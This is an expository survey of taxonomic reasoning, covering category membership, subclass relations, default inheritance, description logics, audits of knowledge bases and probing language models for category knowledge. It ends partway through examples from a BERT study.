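# Taxonomic reasoning in language models: inferring that an instance belongs to a category

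## Inferring category membership: the basic concepts

Taxonomic reasoning means inferring that a particular thing belongs to a category, that the category falls under wider ones, and that the thing therefore has the properties associated with those categories. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. Someone who hears only that Luna is a cat will assume that Luna has a tail, can meow and is a mammal. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) use this example in *COMPS*, their collection of English sentences for testing language models.

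Written out in full, the inference from "Luna is a cat" to "Luna breathes" has five lines.

| Line | In words | In logic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Luna is a cat | cat(luna) | premise |
| 2 | Every cat is a mammal | ∀x (cat(x) → mammal(x)) | premise |
| 3 | Luna is a mammal | mammal(luna) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Every mammal breathes | ∀x (mammal(x) → breathes(x)) | premise |
| 5 | Luna breathes | breathes(luna) | lines 3 and 4 |

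The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if ... then". We derive both line 3 and line 5 by substituting Luna for x, checking that the "if" part is true of her, and concluding the "then" part.

### Two relations behind "is a"

English uses "is a" in both of the first two lines, but they state different things. Line 1 is about membership, the relation between an instance (a particular individual, here Luna) and a category it belongs to. Line 2 is about the subclass relation, which holds between a narrower category and a wider one. In the notation of sets:

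- luna ∈ Cat (Luna is a member of Cat)
- Cat ⊆ Mammal (every member of Cat is also a member of Mammal)

Treating membership (∈) and inclusion (⊆) as the same relation can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, such as inferring from "Luna is a cat" and "cat is a species" that Luna is a species. "Cat is a species" looks like "a cat is a mammal" but has a different form. It makes the category itself a member of another category, alongside the house mouse and the grey wolf, so it is written Cat ∈ Species. Together, luna ∈ Cat and Cat ∈ Species don't imply luna ∈ Species. That inference would need Cat ⊆ Species, which falsely states that every individual cat is a species.

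*WordNet Nouns* (Miller and Hristea, 2006) also distinguishes instances from classes: "Women are numerous" is true of the class, but "Rosa Parks is numerous" is nonsense. WordNet is a large database of English words that links each word to its hypernym, the word for the wider category ("mammal" is a hypernym of "cat", and "cat" a hyponym of "mammal"). Its early versions used the same "is a" link for "a heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman". To separate the two, Miller and Hristea went through 24,073 sets of synonyms by hand and tagged 7,671 of them as instances. They did not always agree. Hristea considered the Bible an instance, like any other sacred text, while Miller considered it a class, because the King James and the Douay are both Bibles. "Beethoven" is an instance when it means the composer and a class when somebody listens to Beethoven. The distinction is therefore a little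 less clear in a dictionary than in logic, which matters for tests such as *Instantiation* (Gupta, Boleda and Padó, 2018), which took its correct instance and category pairs from WordNet.

Database designers avoid the confusion by using two links. In W3C's *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026), the current draft of a web standard for describing data, *rdf:type* states membership and *rdfs:subClassOf* states the subclass relation. If C is a subclass of D, every instance of C is an instance of D. This rule does not apply to membership. A class may be an instance of another class, so "Cat rdf:type Species" is legal, but it does not imply that Luna is a species. W3C gives an example of why a class needs properties of its own. The tax office defines a class of people by their address, and the post office defines one by zip code. The two classes might contain exactly the same people, yet only the first has the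 property that the tax office defined it. The people in that class do not have this property, just as Luna is not a species.

### What follows from what

A taxonomy is a set of categories ordered by the subclass relation, which is transitive, so if A is a subclass of B and B is a subclass of C, then A is a subclass of C. For example, cats are mammals and mammals are animals, so cats are animals. Membership is not transitive, as the species example showed, but a membership step followed by any number of subclass steps is a valid inference. This is why we can infer that Luna is an animal.

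The relation is also asymmetric between different categories. Every cat is a mammal, so if every mammal were also a cat, the two categories would be the same. Strictly, this asymmetry holds for proper inclusion (⊂), since under ⊆ each category is a subclass of itself. Membership also runs in only one direction, since Mumbai is a city but no city is "a Mumbai". Gupta and colleagues include such swapped pairs as wrong items in their test to catch systems that only detect that two words are related. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) manually reviewed models' wrong answers and list reversed conclusions among the common errors, such as "All mammals are cats" where the right answer was "All cats are mammals".

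Property inheritance means inferring that a member of a category has the category's properties. For example, Luna is a mammal and mammals breathe, so Luna breathes. The conclusion is certain here because line 4 covers every mammal. A generic statement such as "birds fly" has exceptions, such as penguins, so it supports only a default conclusion about a particular bird.

Property induction extends what is true of one thing to others of the same kind. In the standard example, given in *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026), people who learn that robins have sesamoid bones readily suppose that sparrows have them too, but are much less sure about whales. This inference depends on a taxonomy, because people are more confident when the two animals are closer in it. It doesn't follow logically, though, and people's judgements also vary with how typical a bird they consider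 the robin.

### Three abilities inside one question

To infer that Luna, a cat, is a mammal, a system must have stored the fact that cats are mammals and combine it with the information in the question that Luna is a cat. A system can have the stored fact and still fail to combine it with that information, so we can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the system lacked the fact or failed to use it.

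Now leave out the word "cat". Luna is small and furry, and she purrs; what is she? The category has become the answer, and the system has to assign an unfamiliar instance to it from her properties. This is a different kind of inference altogether. From "every cat purrs" and "Luna purrs" it does not follow that Luna is a cat, since other things might purr. That she is a cat is a hypothesis that would explain the purring. Sun and Saparov, following the philosopher Charles Peirce, call this abduction and write it like this:

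- Known: ∀x (o(x) → p₁(x)), ∀x (o(x) → p₂(x)), ∀x (o(x) → p₃(x))
- Observed: p₁(A), p₂(A), p₃(A)
- Hypothesis: o(A)

Here o is a category, A is an instance, and the p's are properties. Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. *Comparing methods of category learning* contrasts learning to classify a small furry animal as a cat rather than a dog with learning to infer that a cat will probably purr when petted. In the second task, the learner already has the category label, which may lead to a different mental representation of the same category.

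Researchers can test whether a model knows a fact separately from whether it can use that fact in reasoning. Misra and colleagues check that a model knows a fact before assessing whether it can combine the fact with new information. Sun and Saparov put the facts a model needs into the prompt and use invented category names such as "wumpus", so the model can't rely on stored facts.

### Two ways to question a language model

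Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", it assigns a high probability to "all" and a very low one to "of". (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To produce text, the model picks a next word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it learns facts about categories in the process. For example, the last word of "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers" is easier to predict for a model that has learned that roses, dahlias and peonies are flowers. A prompt is the text a user supplies, and the model's answer is a probable continuation of it.

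So a researcher can look at the probabilities themselves. The usual device is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one element. Misra and colleagues compare

- log p(can fly | A robin)
- log p(can fly | A penguin)

where the words after the bar are the context, and they count the model as right if the first number is larger. The scored phrase is the same on both sides, so its own length and rarity cannot decide the matter, and guessing gives 50%. For Luna one might compare the probability of "breathes" after "Luna is a cat. Therefore, Luna" with its probability after "Luna is a teapot. Therefore, Luna". The alternative is to ask whether Luna breathes and read what the model writes.

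A model's written answer can fail to show a capability the model has. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared asking a model a question with comparing the probabilities it assigns, using six models and tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Comparing probabilities generally worked as well as asking or better, and the two methods agreed less the further the question was from plain next-word prediction. To answer correctly, a model must both have the right preference and report it, so a wrong answer may reflect a failure of reporting. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) describes the same problem, especially in small models. These results are old and come from old models, which in Hu and Levy's case were from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Nobody appears to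 have published the comparison for the models of 2026, which may well have less trouble reporting their preferences.

Using probabilities has other limitations. A sentence can be probable because its words often occur together, and its probability alone doesn't show whether that is the reason. Many current models also write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that precedes the answer, and measuring the probability of "breathes" straight after "Luna" leaves out this reasoning. Probabilities are also often unavailable. During work on *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely next tokens of GPT-4o, and none were available for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1.

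Both methods together can still miss information that a model encodes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell right answers from wrong ones. They used three open models from 2023 and 2024 and about 1,700 factual questions. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any score based on output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The questions were about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Category facts are far more common in text and may be easier to elicit.

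### One right answer, several routes

If a model answers that Luna breathes, we can't tell from the answer alone how the model produced it. The model may have followed steps like the five lines at the start. It may have reproduced "cats breathe", or a similar sentence, from its training text without any inference. Or "cat" and "breathes" may appear in similar contexts often enough to have made "yes" the likelier word.

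People also recall that cats breathe rather than inferring it each time, so recall is not a fault in itself. But a system that depends on recall will fail on animals its training text never mentioned, and a test that cannot separate recall from inference will not reveal this.

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much language models rely on recall when they appear to infer. The models had to decide whether a conclusion follows from a premise. One control used random premises, so that the models had to judge, for example, whether "George Bush resided in Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas", which it does not. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times more likely to wrongly accept a conclusion if they had separately judged it true. They were also 1.6, 1.8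 and 2.0 times more likely to wrongly accept a conclusion when its wording was more common than the premise's. Relying on word frequency often gives the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, but it would fail for Luna, since "cat" is a much more common word than "mammal". These models are now outdated, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on the models of 2026.

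Reliance on word association is an older problem. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) describes systems that were trained on the pairs dog/animal, cat/animal and cow/animal, all labelled correct, and could then accept "animal" as the wider category for any word. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a model that never sees the premise can reach 57.7% accuracy on SNLI, an inference benchmark with three possible labels. A word like "nobody" in the conclusion is enough to suggest the label "contradiction".

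*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points to benchmarks whose answer keys count a conclusion as correct because readers commonly draw it, even if it doesn't logically follow. For example, most readers infer from "Some students managed to pass the exam" that some did not, although the sentence is also true if everyone passed. A model can score well on such items by drawing the conclusions readers usually draw, whether or not they are valid.

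To keep small classifiers from relying on memorised words, Gupta and colleagues made sure that no word in a test pair had appeared in training. If George Washington was in the test, they removed every pair containing George Washington from the training data. Nobody can do that for "cat" with a model trained on much of the web, so researchers invent words instead. Misra and colleagues could expect no model to have memorised "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." But a model might still get it right by associating "robin" with "fly", so they add a distractor, a true but irrelevant statement. Given that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, the model must prefer "a wug can fly" to "a dax can fly". Both versions contain "robin" and "fly", so only the link from wug to robin distinguishes them.

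Sobotka and colleagues work from the training side. They invented a whole taxonomy, creatures and properties alike, and mixed sentences about it into the training text of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Memorisation is then the probability of "bisder chubbles bragely", which the model has seen. Induction is the probability of "ruper chubbles bragely", which it has not, ruper being bisder's closest relative in the taxonomy. A model might of course attach any property at all to ruper, so they subtract a baseline:

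induction advantage = log p(P | ruper) − average of log p(Cᵢ | ruper)

P is the relative's property, and each Cᵢ is a property that the model has seen only with one creature outside ruper's narrowest category. The result is averaged over several sentence templates. A positive value means that the model extends the relative's property along the taxonomy.

Models can still take shortcuts when problems use invented words. Sun and Saparov's tests also use such words, and models did better at inferring a missing membership than a missing subclass relation. With the deepest taxonomies, Gemma 3 27B found hypotheses that explained all the observations in nearly half of the membership problems but only about 10% of the subclass problems. This is probably because a model can solve membership problems without using the category hierarchy. If the prompt includes the fact that Amy is cute, the model can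 search it for a category whose members are cute and write that Amy belongs to that category.

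## How symbolic systems reason about categories, and where they fail

A symbolic system has no word associations, so it can't take shortcuts of this kind. It stores statements such as "every cat is a mammal" as data, and a program combines them by fixed rules. Researchers can prove what the program will conclude from any set of statements without testing it on examples, and these proofs are mostly reassuring. But they don't show whether the stored statements are true. To find that out, someone has to audit the knowledge base (the collection of statements) and count the mistakes, and the results of these audits are much less reassuring.

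### Inheritance by following links

Most of these systems descend from the semantic networks that Ross Quillian designed in the 1960s as a model of human long-term memory. Quillian wanted a memory that could answer questions nobody had anticipated when storing the information. In a semantic network, nodes stand for concepts and links for the relations between them, and each property sits at the most general node it applies to. Suppose "breathes" appears at Mammal and nowhere else. To find out whether Luna breathes, a program takes these steps:

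1. Look for "breathes" at Luna. It isn't there.
2. Follow the link up to Cat and look again. It isn't there either.
3. Follow the link up to Mammal. It is there, so the answer is yes.

The network can infer that Luna breathes, although nobody entered that fact or even the fact that cats breathe. Adding a thousand more cats takes a thousand links, and the network can then infer that they all breathe without any further additions.

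Thomason, Horty and Touretzky (1987), in *A Calculus for Inheritance in Monotonic Semantic Nets*, proved that their rules for networks whose links have no exceptions are sound and complete. This means that the rules produce only conclusions that follow from the links, and that they produce all of them.

### What an "is-a" link can mean

The proof depends on everyone who adds a link meaning the same thing by it, but people building the early networks meant different things. In *What is-a is and isn't* (1983), Ronald Brachman catalogued the common interpretations of the is-a link. He recommended splitting it into its separate meanings and building future systems from those. *Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain* (Burgun and Bodenreider, 2001) lists six meanings that Brachman found for links between two general concepts: subset and superset, generalization and specialization,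 kind-of, conceptual containment, role value restriction, and set and prototype.

Some of these differences hardly matter in practice. "A cat is a mammal" states a subset, while "a triangle is a polygon" states a conceptual containment, since being a polygon is part of what "triangle" means. A program can safely pass properties down either link, but not down a link between a set and its prototype. The typical cat has a tail, but a Manx cat may have none, so a program that treats the typical cat as a category above all cats will wrongly infer that every Manx has a tail.

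Burgun and Bodenreider found a more serious case in the Unified Medical Language System, which merges more than fifty medical vocabularies. It contained the link "Addison's disease is an autoimmune disease". That is true of many cases but not all, because tuberculosis can also cause Addison's disease. The system also has an entry for tuberculous Addison's disease, which is a kind of Addison's disease. Transitivity then implies that tuberculous Addison's disease is an autoimmune disease, which is false. The inference rule worked correctly, and the error came from using a link that means "is always a" to record "is generally a".

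Cyc, a hand-written knowledge base of common sense that Doug Lenat began in 1984, follows Brachman's advice at least for membership and the subclass relation. Its language has one predicate for each, *isa* for membership and *genls* for subclasses, and a rule that connects them:

isa(x, C) and genls(C, D) together imply isa(x, D)

A system can infer that Luna is a mammal, isa(Luna, Mammal), if it knows that Luna is a cat, isa(Luna, Cat), and that all cats are mammals, genls(Cat, Mammal). The rule behind this inference doesn't apply to two isa statements, so the system can't infer that Luna is a species from isa(Luna, Cat) and isa(Cat, Species). The same is true in W3C's standard.

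### Exceptions: the penguin

Separate predicates don't solve the problem with "is generally a", which allows exceptions. Birds generally fly and penguins are birds, but penguins don't fly. The usual solution is to treat "birds fly" as a default that applies unless something more specific overrides it. Etherington (1987) reads a default link from A to B as "Normally A's are B's, but there may be exceptions".

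Suppose a network links a penguin called Pingu to Penguin, and Penguin to Bird. Bird has the default "flies", and Penguin has "does not fly". To determine whether Pingu flies, the program first checks Pingu and finds nothing about flying. It then moves up to Penguin, finds "does not fly", and stops before reaching Bird. For a robin, it would find nothing at Robin, continue to Bird, and answer that robins fly.

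If the program has only been given the fact that Pingu is a bird, it infers that Pingu flies. Once it is given the fact that he is a penguin, it has to withdraw that conclusion. In classical logic a new premise never removes a conclusion, so logicians call reasoning with defaults nonmonotonic. Boutilier (1989) points out that classical semantics therefore cannot capture networks with exceptions, although it handles networks without them fairly well.

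The rule "stop at the nearest answer" can also fail when someone adds a redundant link. Suppose Pingu is linked directly to Bird, which is true but already follows from his being a penguin. There are now two paths of equal length, one from Pingu through Penguin to "does not fly" and one from Pingu through Bird to "flies", so a program that prefers the shortest path cannot choose between them. *A Clash of Intuitions* (Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, 1987) describes the same problem with Clyde, a royal elephant. Elephants are grey and royal elephants are not, but a redundant link from Clyde to Elephant adds an equally short path to "grey".

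One remedy is to compare how specific the categories are instead of counting links. Penguin lies on a path from Pingu to Bird, so its information about Pingu is more specific and overrides Bird's. The redundant link then doesn't change the conclusion.

### Two defaults in conflict: the Nixon diamond

Specificity can't settle every conflict. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A network of these facts forms a diamond, with Nixon at the bottom and Pacifist at the top.

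The links from Nixon to Quaker to Pacifist imply that he is a pacifist, but the link from Nixon to Republican leads to the opposite conclusion. Neither Quaker nor Republican is a subclass of the other, so neither can override the other. A shortest-path program either picks one answer arbitrarily or reports that Nixon both is and isn't a pacifist. Touretzky and his co-authors reject both results and describe two acceptable ones.

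A credulous reasoner concludes as much as it can without contradicting itself. It can't consistently conclude both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he isn't, so it produces two sets of conclusions, called extensions, with one of these conclusions in each. A sceptical reasoner produces a single extension and leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist. In *Resolving Ambiguity in Nonmonotonic Inheritance*, Stein describes credulous reasoning as working out what might be true, and sceptical reasoning as working out what must be true.

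A second conflict complicates that description. Suppose that pacifists are typically anti-military, football fans typically are not, and Nixon is a football fan.

| Reasoner | Is Nixon a pacifist? | Is he anti-military? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous, one extension | yes | yes |
| Credulous, another extension | yes | no |
| Credulous, a third extension | no | no |
| Sceptical, simple version | no conclusion | no |
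| Sceptical, passing the doubt on | no conclusion | no conclusion |

*A Skeptical Theory of Inheritance in Nonmonotonic Semantic Networks* (Horty, Thomason and Touretzky, 1987) proposed the simple version. Its reasoner doesn't conclude that Nixon is a pacifist, so it has no argument that he is anti-military. It therefore accepts the football argument that he isn't. But Nixon might still be a pacifist, and if he were, he might be anti-military, so this conclusion seems too confident. A reasoner avoids this if it carries its doubt about whether he is a pacifist over to whether he is anti-military. In 1987, Horty, Thomason and Touretzky did not know whether anyone could build such a reasoner without first computing all the credulous extensions.

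Their best example, to my mind at least as telling as Nixon, would be out of place without Clyde.

Suppose that Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant, and that royal elephants aren't grey. African elephants are grey only because elephants in general are, so most people would still say that Clyde isn't grey. Now suppose that George is both a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are typically men, and men typically drink beer, but chaplains typically don't. Touretzky and colleagues are much less sure whether George drinks beer than whether Clyde is grey, because the answer depends on how much marines drink, which the network doesn't record. The two networks have exactly the same shape, so no rule based only on shape can treat the two cases differently.

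### Description logics: definitions and guarantees

Another problem with defaults is that a system in which users can cancel any property cannot represent descriptions built up from parts, as Brachman (1985) argued in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*. Suppose a network describes a triangle as a polygon with three sides, but treats both properties as defaults. Someone can then enter a triangle with four sides. Worse, the program can't conclude that a polygon with three sides is a triangle, since the properties no longer determine what belongs to the category.

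Description logics make the opposite choice. They allow real definitions and no exceptions. EL, one of the smallest, has only a few ways to build a category:

- a name, such as Cat, or ⊤, the category of everything
- C ⊓ D, the things that are both C and D
- ∃r.C, the things that have relation r to at least one C

The statement C ⊑ D means that every C is a D. Researchers call this subsumption, and it is the subclass relation extended to categories that have a description instead of a name. Here is a small knowledge base:

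1. Cat ⊑ Mammal
2. Mammal ⊑ Animal
3. Mammal ⊑ ∃hasPart.BonyBackbone
4. BonyBackbone ⊑ Backbone
5. Vertebrate ≡ Animal ⊓ ∃hasPart.Backbone

Line 5 is a definition, so every vertebrate is an animal with a backbone, and every animal with a backbone is a vertebrate. The list doesn't include "cats are vertebrates", but a reasoner, the program that draws the conclusions, can prove it as follows.

| Step | Conclusion | Reason |
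|---|---|---|
| 6 | Cat ⊑ Animal | 1 and 2, by transitivity |
| 7 | Cat ⊑ ∃hasPart.BonyBackbone | 1 and 3, by transitivity |
| 8 | Cat ⊑ ∃hasPart.Backbone | 7 and 4: whatever has a bony backbone has a backbone |
| 9 | Cat ⊑ Animal ⊓ ∃hasPart.Backbone | 6 and 8 together |
| 10 | Cat ⊑ Vertebrate | 9 and the definition in 5 |

The reasoner placed Cat under Vertebrate by comparing descriptions. A network of plain links could not have done this, because no chain of links runs from Cat to Vertebrate.

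The rules for EL are sound, and they are complete for subsumption, so if Cat ⊑ Vertebrate follows from the knowledge base, the reasoner will derive it. Reasoning also takes polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the knowledge base. The reasoner first gives every complex description its own name, and then needs only conclusions of the forms A ⊑ B and A ⊑ ∃r.B. With n names and m relations, there are at most n² + mn² of these. Each step adds at least one conclusion and steps never remove any, so the process ends after at most n² + mn² steps.

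EL has no "or", "not" or "only". It can't state that every vertebrate is a fish, an amphibian, a reptile, a bird or a mammal, so the reasoner can't work out by elimination that Luna is a mammal. Adding "or" raises the worst-case reasoning time from polynomial to exponential. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argued that a tradeoff between expressiveness and speed is unavoidable, so no language is best. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, disputed the case for restricted languages, arguing that they left out too much to be of general use.

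Exceptions also cause problems. Suppose a knowledge base contains Bird ⊑ Flyer and Penguin ⊑ Bird, and its description logic can also express the exception, "nothing is both a penguin and a flyer". With all three statements included, every penguin would have to both fly and not fly, so the reasoner concludes that there are no penguins. Adding a specific penguin, Pingu, makes the whole knowledge base inconsistent.

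### Why Davis and Marcus counted this as a success

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus were generally pessimistic about common sense in machines in their 2015 review, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. But they listed taxonomic reasoning as one of four areas of substantial progress, along with reasoning about time, about actions and change, and about the direction in which quantities change. Their criterion was that each area has a well-understood theory that accounts for a broad range of everyday inferences. For taxonomies, the theory needs only three relations (membership, subset, and disjointness, as between dogs and cats) and a few forms of inference, namely transitivity, inheritance, and default inheritance. They also pointed to description logics, which were already in wide practical use.

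Davis and Marcus acknowledged that their animal example was an easy one. Animal categories have sharp boundaries and form a tree, so any two are either disjoint or nested. Categories of people are less clear. Galileo was a physicist, an astronomer, a professor of mathematics, a native of Pisa and a person charged with heresy, and it isn't obvious which of these are categories and which are just properties. With abstract categories such as event, action and process, even the definitions are uncertain. Davis and Marcus also listed plausible reasoning, including default assumptions, among the problems that remained very much unsolved, which is consistent with the difficulties in the Nixon and George examples.

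Symbolic systems also need facts to reason from, which a theory of inference doesn't supply. Programs that collected facts from the web did better with taxonomic facts than with other kinds. Probase gathered 12 million "is a" relations with 92% accuracy, so nearly a million were wrong. NELL, which had been collecting facts from the web since 2010, had a fairly accurate taxonomy by June 2015, but its coverage was uneven, with 9,047 instances of "amphibian" and none of "poem". It also treated two people as one, classifying "louis_pasteur_and_robert_koch" as a scientist with 99.6% confidence.

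Cyc's staff wrote its facts by hand, which should avoid that sort of mistake. The 2012 public version contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of them taxonomic. But Davis and Marcus found no published, systematic evaluation of what Cyc contains or can do, so its quality was unknown.

### What audits of knowledge bases found

Errors in WordNet can be hard to spot when looking at one link at a time. Burgun and Bodenreider traced the hypernyms of "fever" in version 1.6, where a fever is a symptom, a symptom is evidence, evidence is information, information is cognition or knowledge, and cognition or knowledge is a psychological feature. Each link seems acceptable, but together they imply that a fever is a psychological feature, because the chain shifts from the bodily condition to what a doctor can infer from it.

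*Some Semantic Corrections and Additions to WordNet 1.7* documents 335 corrections to the links between nouns, 146 of which changed the kind of link. That count excludes links the same project converted from subclass to instance. WordNet's editors later made this conversion throughout the database, with Miller and Hristea tagging nouns by hand, and WordNet has since had a separate "instance hypernym" link.

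Wikidata, the database behind many of Wikipedia's facts, is much larger, and anyone can edit it. It too has separate links for "instance of" and "subclass of". In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) checked whether Wikidata's editors can tell the two apart. They compared 311 weekly copies of the database, from October 2014 to January 2021, and looked at what replaced each statement that editors had permanently removed.

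| Removed statement | Now "instance of" | Now "subclass of" | Now both | Now neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instance of | 2.85 million | 44,000 | 106,000 | 703,000 |
| subclass of | 444,000 | 33,000 | 421,000 | 36,500 |

Most removed "instance of" statements were replaced by ones with a better category. Hardenstein Castle, for example, went from "geographical feature" to "ruins". Only about 1% were replaced by "subclass of" statements alone, whereas nearly half of the 935,000 removed "subclass of" statements were replaced by "instance of" statements alone.

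These mistakes affect what a program can infer. "Laboratory centrifuge" was once recorded as an instance of laboratory equipment. Because membership isn't transitive, a program could not conclude that a particular centrifuge was laboratory equipment. An editor fixed this by changing the link to "subclass of". The Chemical Markup Language was recorded as a subclass of "markup language" instead of an instance, so a search for individual markup languages would have missed it.

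Shenoy and colleagues interpret the switches mostly as corrections, since the new link usually seems more sensible. That's reasonable, but the table doesn't give an error rate, because it covers only statements that someone removed and leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed. Bots also make many of Wikidata's edits, so the 444,000 switches may not each reflect a person's confusion.

### How YAGO 4.5 repairs Wikidata

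Suchanek, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *YAGO 4.5*, tried to make Wikidata usable by a reasoner and found many faults in it. In 47 cases, two classes, such as "method" and "technique", were each a subclass of the other, which logically makes them the same class. There were also 15 longer loops. "Scientist" was both a subclass of person and an instance of profession. Only 3% of the more than 2.7 million classes had any instances.

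They kept Wikidata's detailed lower categories but replaced the top of the taxonomy with 41 classes, based mainly on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their content. They also declared most of the top-level classes disjoint, so that nothing can be both a person and an event, for instance. While importing Wikidata's classes, their program left out:

- links that would have closed a loop (57 loops)
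- links that would have put a class under two disjoint top-level classes (9,000)
- links that already followed by transitivity (40,000)
- classes without instances (1.3 million)

Items that are both a class and an instance are harder to represent. English is a class in Wikidata because American English is a kind of English. But Eleanor Roosevelt spoke English, and standard reasoners can't handle a statement that relates a person to a class in this way. YAGO 4.5 therefore creates a "generic instance" of English and records that instance as the language Roosevelt spoke. This means that she spoke one variety of English, but not every variety.

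This doesn't work for the iPhone. An award goes to the product line, not to a generic iPhone or to every individual phone. Suchanek and colleagues therefore made commercial products instances, which means individual phones can't be their members. Both solutions keep the logic intact, though neither is entirely satisfying.

The result has 133,000 classes and 49 million entities, and a reasoner called Pellet took four hours to confirm that it contains no contradiction. That is an achievement, but a consistent knowledge base can still put a castle in the wrong category. The consistency also came partly from omitting material, including 39 million scholarly articles and Wikidata's more philosophical classes.

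Few knowledge bases would pass the same check. Tammet (2020), in *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning*, reports that the version of OpenCyc translated into ordinary logic is inconsistent. He argues that others would become inconsistent as soon as someone added obvious facts such as "a cat is not a dog". The 9,000 links that YAGO had to drop suggest that he is right. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner could use an inconsistent knowledge base to prove that Luna is a teapot. Cyc itself limits this problem by dividing its knowledge into sections and requiring only that each section be consistent. Tammet proposes that when a reasoner finds a proof of a contradiction that is unrelated to the question, it should discard the proof and keep searching.

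He also took a first look through WordNet, ConceptNet, NELL, YAGO, DBpedia and OpenCyc, and found nothing from which a program could derive that birds fly but penguins and dead birds don't. Researchers had worked for decades on how to reason with that example, but nobody seemed to have put it into the large knowledge bases.

### Joining a language model to a reasoner

Language models and symbolic systems have roughly opposite strengths. Language models have learned an enormous number of everyday facts, but their inferences from those facts are not guaranteed to be valid. One approach is to have the model handle the language and a symbolic reasoner do the inference.

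In *OA-RAG*, Yang, Chen and Gao (2026) built such a system for ontologies, which are knowledge bases that define the categories and relations of a field in a description logic. The model first tries to answer the question on its own. It can then send three kinds of queries. DESCRIBE returns what the ontology contains about a category, such as its definition and parents. ASK checks whether one category falls under another. SELECT finds all categories that meet given conditions. The model reads the results, sends more queries if needed, and writes an answer with the evidence it used.

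The language model has to interpret the question, choose the right terms and write the query, and the reasoner then works out what follows. The guarantees from description logic cover only the reasoner's part. If the model queries the wrong category, the result will be correct for that category but won't answer the original question. The model can also misinterpret a correct result. A statement that the reasoner labels "Not Entailed" may still be true, because the ontology may be incomplete, and the prompt has to explain this.

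For their main test, Yang and colleagues generated 1,500 questions from three large ontologies, covering genes, food and clinical medicine. Some were multiple-choice, and others asked the model to find categories that met several conditions, with no options to choose from. In a second version of the test, they took many of the formal statements out of the ontologies and put the same information into the written definitions, where the reasoner can't use it. These are the percentages of correct answers with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

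| System | Formal statements: multiple-choice | Formal statements: open | Moved into text: multiple-choice | Moved into text: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with chain of thought | 61.1 | 12.7 | 61.4 | 13.0 |
| Model that searches the ontology step by step | 69.2 | 31.5 | 65.3 | 32.9 |
| OA-RAG | 79.9 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 23.2 |

The reasoner helped most with the open questions, where the score rose from 12.7% to 62.0%. When the information was in the text instead, the score dropped to 23.2%, below that of the simpler search. Fine-tuning on the clinical ontology helped far less. Llama-3-8B, an older model, scored 7.8% on the open questions by itself, 11.2% after fine-tuning, and 45.0% with OA-RAG.

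Since the reasoner also helped to produce the answer key, a model that always sent the right query would answer every question correctly. The remaining errors are therefore mostly failures to send the right query. Across both models and both versions of the test, the system retrieved all the evidence it needed for 61.7% of the multiple-choice questions but only 23.6% of the open ones. When it retrieved the evidence, it usually cited it.

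The gain nearly vanished on 6,781 questions from existing medical tests, which were not built from an ontology. Qwen averaged 84.7% without any queries and 84.9% with the full system. Some answers did improve. In one case, the model first attributed a patient's liver failure after an operation to a blood transfusion. It then looked up "Halothane hepatitis", found that the anaesthetic halothane causes it, and corrected its answer. But the ontology stated that fact outright, so the model only had to look it up. Yang and her co-authors tested only these two small models, so it is unclear how much a reasoner would add to the strongest models of 2026.

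## Testing what language models know about categories with direct questions

Auditors of WordNet and Wikidata could read the category links directly in the database. A language model's knowledge of categories is stored in its weights rather than in readable links. The closest thing to an audit is to ask the model many questions, such as whether a cat is a mammal, and count the wrong answers. The prompt contains only the question, so the model has to supply the facts itself, whereas tests that state the premises measure only inference.

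### "A robin is a ..."

Many early tests used BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in a missing word in a sentence. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tried it on 72 sentences about 18 common nouns. Each noun had four:

- A robin is a bird.
- A robin is a tree.
- A robin is not a bird.
- A robin is not a tree.

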